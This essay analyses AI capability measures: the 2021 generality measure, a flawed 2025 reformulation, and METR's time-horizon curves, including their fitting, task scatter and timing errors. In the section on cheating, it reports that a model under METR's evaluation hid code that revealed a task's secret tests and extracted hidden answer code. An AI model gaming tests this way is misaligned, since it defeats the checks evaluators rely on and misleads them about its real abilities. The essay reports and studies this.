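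**Letter series.** The subjects had to continue a series of letters or fill a gap in one. The difficulty measure, Levin's $Kt$, is the lowest total of program length plus the logarithm of the steps taken, among all programs that solve the problem. Most of the 48 people were more general than the purpose-built programs. Repdiff and another program based on arithmetic progressions had high capabilities, between 11 and 12, because they solved difficult series that followed their kind of pattern, but they failed easy series that followed another.

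Some of the programs gave the same letter as the answer to every problem. These have no instability, so their low generality must come from task scatter, as B's does. The program that always answered "a" did better than the rest because "a" was the solution to a few easy problems. For the people, instability could also contribute to low generality. Among the people alone, mean generality was 0.45, and more capable people tended to be more general (correlation 0.36).

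In the odour span test, a rat has to tell a new scent from scents it has already met, and the task gets harder as the number of scents to remember grows, up to 71. Most of the rats had an almost flat curve, making only slightly more errors as scents were added. This didn't support the usual scoring method, which counts how many correct choices a rat makes in a row from the start and so assumes that it performs perfectly until its memory is full.

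An average $\gamma$ of 0.28 for curves described as very close to constant also suggests that the paper uses the signed root. Without the root, the typical squared spread would be more than a quarter below the flat value.

They conclude that a rat may be very good at some trials and very bad at others of the same difficulty, like B. But a rat with the same middling chance of success on every trial, like C, would produce the same flat curve, so $\Gamma$ can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

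In an object recognition test, a distorted picture appeared for a tenth of a second, and the subject then chose which of two objects it had shown. The eight subjects were six neural networks, 1,472 people pooled as one subject, and five macaques pooled as another. People had the highest capability and generality, and the correlation between the two was 0.92 across the subjects.

According to the paper, the set-up alone may have caused this correlation. The pictures covered only a small range of difficulty, so a strong subject's curve stayed high until the end of the range and then stopped, much like a step. Each result was also an average, taken over far more people than macaques.

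Pooling results can also understate generality. If half the people in a group are perfect up to difficulty 1 and the other half up to difficulty 3, each person has infinite generality, but the group's curve has a spread of 1 and therefore a generality of 1. People and macaques scored above 0.6 on all the easiest pictures and none of the networks did, a finding that doesn't depend on any of these formulas.

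Generality showed no relevant decline as capability rose, except among the iris classifiers with one of the two difficulty measures. Such a decline would have been a version of a law proposed by the psychologist Charles Spearman, according to which a general factor explains less of the variation among abler people.

### Generality depends on the difficulty scale

The iris dataset describes 150 flowers of three species, and a classifier must identify each flower's species from four petal and sepal measurements. One way to measure a flower's difficulty is to find the ten flowers with the most similar measurements and calculate the share that belong to another species. Another is to build a decision tree, which sorts flowers by yes/no questions, and count the questions needed to classify the flower.

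With the first measure, the most general classifier, with a spread of 0.113, was an NBTree, which combines a decision tree with a simple probability model. With the second, it was a support vector machine, which separates classes by drawing boundaries between them. The most capable classifier also changed, from a neural network to a linear discriminant, and the correlation between capability and generality went from −0.32 to 0.11. Only the numbers on the horizontal axis had changed, since all 419 classifiers' predictions were the same under both measures.

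The differences between tests need the same caution, because mean generality also indicates, according to the paper, how well the difficulty measure explains the subjects' behaviour. The people in the maze test may have averaged only 0.31 because they were erratic or specialised, or because the features of a maze don't capture what people find hard. Mean generality was 0.74 or higher in every row of the table where difficulty came from the results of a group of subjects. We would expect higher values there even if those subjects were no more general, because the scale reflects what similar subjects found hard.

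The chess analysis uses this kind of scale, taking each opponent's final score in the 2005 and 2015 computer championships as the difficulty of beating it. It reports higher average generality in 2015, when no low-ranked program beat a high-ranked one. Hernández-Orallo had earlier found average $\Gamma$ values of 0.52 for 2005 and 0.87 for 2015. But the 2021 summary gives a mean $\gamma$ of 0.73 for 2005 and 0.41 for 2015. The 2015 entry is probably a copying error, because it has the same two figures, 0.41 and 0.32, as the entry for letter series.

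Changing the difficulty scale can alter the scores even if the tasks stay in the same order. Suppose the testers made levels 3 and 4 twice as wide, so that the scale ran from 0 to 6. A would still have a capability of 2 and no spread. B's capability would rise from 2 to 3, because its flat curve would extend over a longer scale, and its $\Gamma$ would fall from 0.5 to 0.33. B would then have a higher capability than A without solving another task. Testers face this choice of scale whenever they measure difficulty by how long a task takes humans, since they can use minutes or the logarithm of minutes.

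A single difficulty scale can also hide a pattern in an agent's results. Burnell and colleagues extended the area measure to several features at once and tried it on 68 agents from a competition to fetch a reward in a simulated arena. Two of the agents, Sparklemotion and Juohmaru, had similar success rates. Juohmaru did well when the reward was large and close, while Sparklemotion's results looked unpredictable whatever the reward's size and distance. But Sparklemotion was fairly good at reaching rewards on its left and bad at reaching those on its right, and Burnell and colleagues had classed the reward's side as irrelevant to difficulty. Sparklemotion therefore looked like C but was at least partly a B.

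### A restatement with a different formula

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that evaluators of language models should measure generality instead of intelligence. They say tests of intelligence rest on the assumptions that a fixed set of tasks can represent what matters and that a real trait called intelligence underlies success. They think evaluation needs neither. They also compare published scores and find that models that do better on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, don't necessarily do better in human preference votes or on practical tasks such as question answering.

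Their case for generality rests on the characteristic curve. A mean score can't distinguish a system that fails only trivial tasks from one that fails only the hardest, and it can't be used to predict how either would do on a different mix of tasks, so an evaluation must consider the curve's shape. The argument is good, but by the same standard the curve isn't enough either, because B and C have the same curve and only C benefits from retries.

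The formula is a bigger problem. Dhar and colleagues say that they follow the 2021 relation between generality and spread, but they define spread as

$$S^2 = \int_0^\infty (h-\bar h)^2\,\psi(h)\,dh$$

where $\bar h$ is the average difficulty of the agent's successes. This measures how widely the successes range around their own average. The 2021 spread measures how far the curve departs from a step. An agent that solves everything up to a high difficulty has successes over a wide range, so the new formula penalises it.

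Take an agent that is perfect from 0 to 4. Its average difficulty is 2, and

$$S^2 = \int_0^4 (h-2)^2\,dh = \frac{16}{3}, \qquad S \approx 2.31, \qquad \Gamma \approx 0.43.$$

For Agent C, which flips a coin over the same range, $\psi$ is 0.5 throughout. The integral is half as large, so $S \approx 1.63$ and $\Gamma \approx 0.61$. Agent C therefore scores as more general than the agent that never fails. Under the 2021 formula, the agent that never fails has infinite generality and C has 0.5.

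Fewer successes can raise the score further. An agent that passed a random tenth of all tasks would get 1.37, more than Agent A's 1.22. An agent that passed only levels 3 and 4 would tie with A, because the formula doesn't depend on where on the scale the successes lie. This contradicts the paper's description of a small spread as success concentrated on the easier tasks. Dividing the integral by the area would make it a proper variance but wouldn't help much, because the perfect agent and the coin-flipper would then tie at 0.87.

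The 2021 spread is also a standard deviation, but it is taken over the cut-offs, which lie where the curve falls. For any curve that starts at 1 and falls to 0, replacing $\psi(h)$ in the integral with $-d\psi/dh$ and $\bar h$ with $\Psi$ recovers the original formula.

Earlier in the paper, Dhar and colleagues define generality differently, as a model's expected performance over all tasks, which is the mean that they go on to reject. By this definition, A, B and C would all score 0.5. In two theorems about averages of this kind, they state that testing on $n$ tasks instead of one reduces the estimation error by a factor of about $\sqrt n$. The proof of the first theorem includes an error term for the choice of tasks, which doesn't shrink when testers collect more samples per task, but the final bound omits it. They report no value of $\Gamma$ for any model, so the faulty formula has not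 affected any ranking in the paper.

### Language models

No one appears to have published a value of the 2021 measure for a language-model agent. Calculating one would be easy, since it requires only the agent's results and a difficulty value for each task.

The Spanish and British researchers who developed the measure have since turned to language models. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) places tasks on scales of what they demand from a model and draws a characteristic curve for each model. Its glossary defines generality as regularity and sharpness in a system's capability levels. "Sharpness" still refers to a steep drop, while "regularity" seems to add that the levels should be similar across different abilities. CSER, a Cambridge research centre where one of the 2021 authors works, also lists *How General-Purpose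 Is a Language Model?*, by Burden, Hernández-Orallo and others, so the group may have calculated related measures for models without tools.

Work on agents has mostly gone back to comparing subject areas. The survey *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) measures how much an agent's accuracy varies between categories of task, and sets high overall accuracy with low variance as the goal. Its example is a booking agent that gets 95% of airline reservations right but does poorly on hotels and car rentals.

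This variance can separate B from C, which the 2021 spread can't do. Suppose that half the tasks at each level involve code and half involve spreadsheets, and that B solves exactly the code tasks. Its accuracy is 1 on code and 0 on spreadsheets, which gives a variance of 0.25. A and C both have an accuracy of 0.5 in each category, so their variance is 0. Since A has no spread and C has a spread of 2, the two measures together distinguish all three agents, apart from sampling error. This works only if the testers choose categories that match B's strengths. If they had sorted the tasks by length or by programming language, B could have an accuracy of 0.5 in every category, and the two measures couldn't separate it from C.

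## METR's 50% and 80% time horizons

METR also derives its best-known measure from a characteristic curve, using human completion time as the difficulty scale. An agent's 50% *time horizon* is how long a task takes a human when the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed it to compare systems too far apart in ability for any one benchmark. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. These figures describe the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works, since agents usually finish much faster than people do.

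### From pass rates to a curve

METR's enlarged January 2026 suite has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. The shortest tasks, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take a person a few seconds. Longer ones include fixing the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes) and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies (8 hours). None takes longer than about 30 hours.

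METR gets these lengths by paying professionals to attempt the tasks and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, METR had too few valid times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts, which METR ignores, raises the horizons by 28–47%.

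Each agent typically attempts each task eight times. METR then fits the curve

$$P(\ell) = \frac{1}{1+(\ell/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\ell$ is the human length of a task, $P$ is the predicted success rate, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ is the *slope*. This is the exam formula from the Atari study, with $\log h$ as the ability and $\log \ell$ as the difficulty, except that the slope now belongs to the agent instead of the task. Because human times fix the difficulties in advance, METR can fit each agent separately, and an agent's horizon doesn't depend on which other agents METR tested.

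The formula is easier to interpret as odds:

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \left(\frac{h}{\ell}\right)^{\beta}$$

Setting $P$ to any success rate $p$ and solving for the length gives the horizon at that rate:

$$\ell_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At $p = 0.5$ the bracket is 1, so the horizon is $h$. At $p = 0.8$ the bracket is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is $h$ divided by $4^{1/\beta}$. The steeper the curve, the closer together the two horizons are.

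### Claude Opus 4.5 from 20% to 99%

On the original suite, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes. A reader's comment under *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a blog post that reanalyses METR's data, gives this as 10.64 times its 80% horizon, which is therefore about 27 minutes. The slope follows from the ratio:

$$\beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln 10.64} \approx 0.59$$

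With this slope, halving the length of a task raises the odds of success by half. The two parameters also fix every other horizon.

| Predicted success rate | Human task length |
|---|---|
| 20% | 51 hours |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 95% | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds |

The last row, which suggests that Opus 4.5 can't be trusted with tasks longer than a few seconds, is an extrapolation from the shape of the formula. The 51 hours in the first row is also an extrapolation, because no task in the suite is that long. The 80% figure is not a separate measurement either. METR points out that a curve with two parameters can't fit its top and bottom independently, so an agent that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

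METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. It estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, more than the whole suite contains. Even then the measurement would be rough, because an agent with a true failure rate of 1% would fail about three of the 300 tasks, give or take 1.7. If the tasks were too similar, they might not include the kind that the agent fails in actual use. METR says the tasks would also have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time. It expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, since those two have grown at similar rates.

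### Why Agents B and C get the same curve

METR chooses $h$ and $\beta$ to maximise the log-likelihood, which measures how well the predicted success rates match the results:

$$\log L = \sum_t w_t\left[S_t \log P(\ell_t) + (1-S_t)\log\big(1-P(\ell_t)\big)\right]$$

Here $S_t$ is the agent's observed pass rate on task $t$, and the weight $w_t$ is 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so that large families don't dominate. Now take all the tasks of one length $\ell$. They share the same prediction $P(\ell)$, so their part of the sum is

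$$W_\ell\left[\bar S_\ell \log P(\ell) + (1-\bar S_\ell)\log\big(1-P(\ell)\big)\right]$$

where $W_\ell$ is their total weight and $\bar S_\ell$ is their weighted average pass rate. The individual pass rates have dropped out. An agent that always passes half of the one-hour tasks therefore contributes exactly as much as one that passes every one-hour task half the time.

Agents B and C have the same flat fitted curve, so neither has a definite 50% horizon. Agent A's curve drops vertically, so its 50% and 80% horizons are the same.

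Real agents get worse as tasks get longer, so suppose that B and C do too. Let the four levels be tasks of 4, 16, 64 and 256 minutes, on which both agents average 90%, 70%, 30% and 10%. B always passes the same nine of the ten 4-minute tasks and fails the tenth, always passes the same seven of the ten 16-minute tasks and fails the other three, and so on. C has a 90% chance of passing each 4-minute task, a 70% chance of passing each 16-minute task, and so on. The fit gives both agents a slope of 1.09, a 50% horizon of 32 minutes and an 80% horizon of 9 minutes.

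An agent with an 80% horizon of 9 minutes may therefore pass each nine-minute task in 80% of trials, as C does, or pass about four in five such tasks every time and never pass the fifth, as B does. If a user picks a nine-minute task at random and needs it done right five times in a row, B has an 80% chance of success and C has a 33% chance. If one success in two trials is enough, C has a 96% chance and B still has an 80% chance.

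Only the confidence interval would give any sign of the difference between B and C. METR calculates it by resampling task families, then tasks, then trials, and refitting the curve each time. If we ignore families, B's interval would be about twice as wide as C's with eight trials per task, because swapping one task for another changes B's results more. METR doesn't use the interval to distinguish such agents, and the interval's width also depends on the agent's position in the suite.

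METR's agents are closer to B than its formula assumes. Nguyen and Fithian counted how often an agent's repeated trials on a single task all had the same result. If the fitted curves gave the true success probability of every task, this would happen in about 60% of the sets of trials, but it happened in 83%.

### An agent can raise its 50% horizon by failing easy tasks

The same formula has a stranger consequence. Suppose an agent passes every 4-minute and 16-minute task, 90% of the 64-minute tasks and 60% of the 256-minute tasks. Then suppose it starts failing 10% of the 4-minute tasks, while its results on the rest stay the same.

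| Pass rates at 4, 16, 64 and 256 minutes | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 100%, 90%, 60% | 5.4 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 90%, 100%, 90%, 60% | 12.1 hours | 1.5 hours |

The agent got worse, but its 50% horizon more than doubled. The first curve predicts 99.9% success on the 4-minute tasks, so one failure there adds $-\log 0.001 = 6.9$ to the negative log-likelihood, ten times as much as a failure on a task with even odds. To reduce this penalty, the fit has to lower its predictions for short tasks. It can only do this by making the whole curve shallower, which raises its predictions for long tasks. There are no tasks longer than 256 minutes to keep those predictions low.

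In a March 2026 note, METR reported the same effect in its own data. METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every trial of every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better than the real ones, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. The 50% horizon fell substantially only for Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time and so the fewest tasks beyond it.

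A measure of reliability should fall when an agent occasionally fails easy tasks. The 80% horizon does at least fall, but near the top of the task suite the 50% horizon can rise.

METR had also mistakenly made its curves too shallow. Until 3 March 2026, its software used regularisation, a common technique, to penalise steep slopes without good justification. Removing this penalty cut recent agents' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

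### Other curves, and one slope for everyone

The March note tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the curve. One capped predicted success at 99.5% to allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks. Another used a curve that approaches 100% much more slowly. Others minimised the squared error, which penalises confident mistakes less, or fitted the data without assuming a formula. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable alternatives differed by a factor of about 1.5 at the 50% horizon and 2 at the 80% horizon. Across recent agents, these alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

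These changes are large, but METR's confidence intervals are wider. For Opus 4.5, the 95% interval was 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR considers the choice of tasks the biggest source of uncertainty, ahead of the choice of curve.

To compare the curves, METR left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each agent's curve to the rest, and checked how well the curve predicted results on the missing family. The ordinary logistic curve with one slope shared by all agents predicted best. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 26 agents and 12 scoring methods, and the shared slope beat METR's original fit on 11 of the 12 methods.

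The slope of an agent's logistic curve, $\beta$, is the obvious measure of generality in METR's data. If difficulty is the logarithm of task length, the curve's 2021 spread is $\pi/(\sqrt3\,\beta)$, so generality is about 0.55 times the slope. For Opus 4.5 the spread is 3.1, which means its cut-off varies by a factor of about 22 in either direction. But if separate slopes make the predictions worse, the differences between agents' fitted slopes are too noisy to rely on. Real differences may exist, but about 230 tasks aren't enough to measure them usefully.

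A shared slope also makes the 80% horizon redundant, because it could be calculated from the 50% horizon. The ratio between the two would be the same for every agent, and METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply that the 50% horizon would be about five times the 80% horizon.

Nguyen and Fithian kept the shared slope but let difficulty rise unevenly with the time humans need for a task. In their fit, difficulty barely changes between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as tenfold increases. Their curves did better than the shared-slope baseline on all 12 scores. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for the strongest agents their curves and the baseline's are nearly the same.

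Their model also gives each agent an ability score, which has no units. Oddly, when they rescaled these scores to fit METR's chart, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$), and better than their own improved horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good chart of ability with slightly wrong labels on its vertical axis.

### What counts as a pass

Fitting the curve requires every trial to be a pass or a fail, but many tasks, especially the longer ones, give partial credit. METR therefore sets a passing score for each task. For most tasks, this is the target score that the human professionals also had to reach. RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each, has no such target, so METR uses the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

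A cut-off can make nearly constant scores look unstable. If the cut-off is 0.50 and an agent scores between 0.48 and 0.52 every time, it passes some trials and fails others, and looks like Agent C. A second agent that always scores 0.47 counts as a consistent failure, although its work is nearly as good.

Kwa and colleagues also tried using the partial scores directly. This gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 50% horizon of nearly two hours, about the same as the pass/fail horizon of the stronger o3. They think this method captures more information from the eight-hour tasks but overstates what recent agents can do, because averaging a score of 0.5 is usually easier than doing human-level work half the time.

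A few long tasks can also move the horizon a lot. When METR left out the tasks whose text is public, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 dropped from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because all five RE-Bench tasks are public. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had passed 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its trials, and Opus 4.6 passed 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is good at this kind of optimisation problem. That would be a case of task scatter. An agent that is strong in one subject can gain several hours of horizon if that subject is common among the longest tasks.

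Cheating causes a worse problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. In some submissions, the model hid code that revealed a task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's 50% horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores the trials in which it cheated.

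| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as a failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as a success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the agent couldn't have solved the task honestly, which nobody knows. Leaving out the trials where it cheated removes all the data for several of the long tasks that determine the horizon. Counting cheating as success gives the agent credit for work it didn't do. The standard method also makes a tendency to cheat look like inability. If the agent cheats in some trials of a task and solves it in others, it looks unreliable, and if it cheats every time, the task looks too hard for it.

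### The length at which people and agents are level

People also fail more often on longer tasks, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes a horizon without a fixed success rate. It fits a curve to METR's human attempts as well and looks for the length at which the human and agent curves cross. Below that length the agent is more reliable than the people, and above it the people are more reliable. Setting the two curves equal gives

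$$\log \ell^* = \frac{\beta_{\text{agent}}\log h_{\text{agent}} - \beta_{\text{human}}\log h_{\text{human}}}{\beta_{\text{agent}}-\beta_{\text{human}}}$$

GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, compared with 98 minutes for the people, and the crossing comes at about 4.5 hours. Measured by the crossing, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

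The crossing is very sensitive to small changes in the slopes because the difference between them is in the denominator. Opus 4.5 has a slope of 0.40 per doubling of task length and the human curve has 0.38, which puts the crossing at 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. With these rounded slopes, raising Opus 4.5's from 0.40 to 0.41 would cut the crossing roughly a thousandfold. If its slope fell below the human one, there would be no upper limit. The post warns against taking the 444 billion literally. It also gives a crossing of 35.9 minutes for Opus 4.5 under a stronger human baseline, in which people succeed on 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of the fitted 22%.

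The human curve is also a weak reference. METR paid people bonuses for success and speed, so it was often in their interest to give up early and move on. Kwa and colleagues consider the resulting human horizon of about 1.5 hours artificially low. The curve also pools many people with different skills, which makes it flatter than their individual curves, as in the object recognition test. An agent whose slope matches the human one may therefore be only as consistent as a mixed group of contractors, which is a lower standard than the consistency of a single contractor.

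### The argument over 50%

Kwa and colleagues defend the 50% threshold mainly on statistical grounds. To measure a horizon at any success rate, testers need many tasks that the agent passes at about that rate, and near 100% they also need almost flawless grading. The problem grows quickly as the success rate rises. Under the formula for Opus 4.5, going from 50% to 51% success changes the task length by about 7%, while going from 98% to 99% changes it by a factor of 3.3.

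METR argues that the choice of success threshold makes little difference to its main result, the growth rate of time horizons. In the original study, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days, although the 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter.

The most practical objection to the 50% horizon is that people rarely delegate work to someone who fails half the time. METR agrees that users can't necessarily delegate every task shorter than the 50% horizon, and that some tasks are only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's internal data on real research work to show that the 80% horizon there grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He attributes this mainly to real work being messier than benchmark tasks. If so, using a stricter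 threshold on the same benchmark wouldn't make the forecasts match the data.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that requiring a 50% success rate from an agent may set a much higher bar than human performance, because METR's human curve, extended to tasks of a month, predicts that people would succeed only about 3% of the time. The 3% figure comes from extending a doubtful curve far beyond the data, but the post is right that neither the 50% nor the 80% threshold is based on measured human performance.

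There is a good case for using the 50% horizon to track progress over several years. Switching to the 80% horizon helps less than it seems to when deciding what to delegate, because it is calculated from the same two parameters as the 50% horizon and still averages over tasks. A user would learn more from knowing whether the agent fails the same 27-minute tasks every time.

### Longer tasks in late 2026

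METR has had trouble keeping its task suite hard enough for the agents it tests. The January 2026 version raised the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called it nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

On 20 November 2026, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds tasks that METR expects to take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended tasks. In one of these, agents had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Graders may disagree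 on such judgments, which is another possible source of measurement noise.

Longer tasks should help estimate the right-hand end of the curve more precisely, which would make the 50% horizon less sensitive to failures on easy tasks. But Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty may not keep rising with the logarithm of human time beyond a day, just as it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. If difficulty levels off again, a small improvement in an agent could raise its horizon from days to weeks.

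## Why success curves are flatter than the agent: task scatter and errors in task length

METR's curve predicts success using only the time a human needs, so it treats all one-hour tasks as equally hard. But some one-hour tasks are much harder for agents than others, and some of the recorded times are wrong. Either problem makes an agent's success rate fall gradually as recorded length increases, even if the agent passes every task below some true difficulty and fails every task above it.

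### A difficulty for each task

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a post on the forum LessWrong, refitted METR's results with an item response model, the kind used for the Atari games. The model ties each task's difficulty to human time, but loosely:

$$b_t = \mu + \kappa\log \ell_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the human length of task $t$, $\mu$ and $\kappa$ are the same for all tasks, and $\varepsilon_t$ is a random amount by which the task is harder or easier than its length suggests. METR's fit in effect sets every $\varepsilon_t$ to zero. Moss can estimate these terms because many agents attempted the same tasks. If most agents do worse on a task than its length predicts, the model raises its estimate of that task's difficulty.

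The scatter is large. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long, so a difficult ten-minute task is like an average 47-minute one. At two standard deviations, the factor is about 23.

With this much scatter, "the length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time" can mean two things. Moss calls them the typical and the marginal horizon:

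- The *typical* 80% horizon is the length at which the agent has an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty for its length.
- The *marginal* 80% horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance on a task picked at random from all those of that length.

The two horizons agree at 50% because unusually easy tasks offset unusually hard ones. At 80%, an easy task can raise the chance of success by at most 20 percentage points, while a hard one can lower it by up to 80, so the marginal horizon is shorter.

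For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss gets a typical 80% horizon of 21.1 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes. METR's figure is about 15 minutes. Moss concludes that METR calculated something close to the typical horizon, and that its 80% figures therefore overstate what agents can do by roughly a factor of ten. The effect on forecasts is much smaller, usually a year or two at most, because the scatter lowers every agent's horizon by a similar factor and doesn't change the growth rate.

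### Which horizon METR measures

Thomas Kwa, one of the main developers of METR's method, replied under the post that the method is closer to the marginal definition. When METR fits its curve, the results near one hour include every trial of every task of about that length, however hard. METR doesn't calculate an average difficulty for each length, so it can't calculate a typical horizon.

Suppose agent B always solves eight of ten one-hour tasks and never solves the other two. METR's fit uses B's 80% success rate at one hour, even though B would succeed every time on a one-hour task of average difficulty.

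Moss objected that a marginal horizon requires averaging over the task difficulties, which METR doesn't do. Barry, a statistician who works with METR, answered that a model needs this averaging only if it has separate task difficulties. In a model without them, the shape of the curve already reflects the scatter. Moss then withdrew the claim that METR measures the typical horizon, although the summary at the top of the post still makes it.

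I think Kwa and Barry are right that METR's logistic curve estimates the average success rate over all tasks of a given length. Nguyen and Fithian treat it the same way. To get that average from a model that gives each task its own difficulty, they had to take the extra step of averaging over the scatter in difficulty.

This settles which definition to use, but the estimates still differ. Barry also built a Bayesian model and used the marginal definition, but his 80% horizons for recent agents were about twice as long as METR's. He noted that his 50% horizons were also often somewhat longer, and that most of the differences were within the margin of error. Kwa compared the figures for the newest agent in Moss's analysis at the time, which Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5:

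| 80% horizon | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Moss, typical | about 110 |
| METR | 42 |
| Moss, marginal | 5 |

If Barry's factor of two holds for this agent, his marginal horizon would be over 80 minutes, compared with Moss's 5. Barry guessed that the difference came from tasks that no human had been timed on. METR labels each task's length as either a baseline, meaning that at least one person completed the task while being timed, or an estimate. Moss had treated both kinds alike, so errors in the estimates counted as scatter in difficulty. Barry had handled them separately and calculated horizons from the baselined tasks only. Moss hadn't looked into how METR obtained the times, and agreed that treating both kinds alike could explain the shorter horizons.

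### How scatter flattens a curve

The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Let $x = \log h - \log \ell$ be how far a task's length lies below the agent's 50% horizon, on a logarithmic scale. On a task that is harder than its length suggests by $\varepsilon$, the agent succeeds with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(x-\varepsilon)}}.$$

We want the average of this over all tasks of one length, with $\varepsilon$ normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $s$. The average has no exact formula, but the logistic curve is close to the cumulative normal curve $\Phi$:

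$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} \approx \Phi(cz), \qquad c=\sqrt{\pi/8}$$

This value of $c$ gives both curves the same slope at $z=0$. Now $\Phi(cz)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable $Z$ is below $cz$, so the average success rate is

$$\Pr\big(Z < c\beta(x-\varepsilon)\big) = \Pr\big(Z + c\beta\varepsilon < c\beta x\big).$$

The sum $Z + c\beta\varepsilon$ is also normal, with variance $1+c^2\beta^2s^2$. Dividing by its standard deviation gives $\Phi\big(c\beta x/\sqrt{1+c^2\beta^2s^2}\big)$, which is approximately a logistic curve again, with the slope

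$$\beta' = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{1+\pi\beta^2s^2/8}}.$$

The averaged curve still passes through 50% at $x=0$, so the 50% horizon doesn't change and only the slope does. The 2021 spread is the standard deviation of an agent's cut-off. The scatter adds its own variance, so the squared spread rises by exactly $s^2$.

This calculation casts doubt on the size of Moss's gap between the typical and marginal 80% horizons. A scatter factor of 4.7 corresponds to $s = \ln 4.7 \approx 1.55$. The gap is widest for an agent with a perfect step, which passes every task up to its cut-off. Its typical 80% horizon equals its 50% horizon, but its marginal 80% horizon is $e^{-0.84\times1.55} \approx 0.27$ times as long, because 80% of a normal distribution lies below 0.84 standard deviations above the mean. Scatter of this size can therefore separate the two horizons by a factor of at most 3.7, but Moss's figures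 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet differ by a factor of 26.

The post attributes the whole gap to scatter in difficulty, but something else must contribute, perhaps differences in discrimination between tasks or an error in the calculation. Kwa said he wasn't sure why the marginal figure was so low.

### How wrong the human times are

In a March 2026 note by Barry, METR measured the errors in its task lengths. For baselines, it compared the times of different people who had completed the same task. About 80% of individual times were within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, as estimated from the average. For estimates, it used tasks that a researcher had estimated before anyone was timed on them. About 80% of those estimates were within a factor of 4.

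The error in the natural logarithm of task length has a standard deviation of $0.78/\sqrt n$ for a task with $n$ successful baselines and 1.05 for a task whose length was estimated. The figure for estimates may be too low for the tasks that matter most, since METR could only check estimates for tasks that somebody finished. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

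Suppose that Agent A, the perfect step, attempts tasks whose true log lengths scatter around the recorded ones with $s = 1.05$. Its success rate at recorded length $\ell$ is $\Phi(x/s)$. This reaches 80% when $x = 0.84 \times 1.05 = 0.88$, so

$$\frac{\ell_{80}}{\ell_{50}} = e^{-0.88} \approx 0.41.$$

Errors in the recorded task times alone would make an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour appear to have an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, even though it never fails a task that truly takes under an hour. A reader would probably conclude, wrongly, that the agent is unreliable on half-hour tasks.

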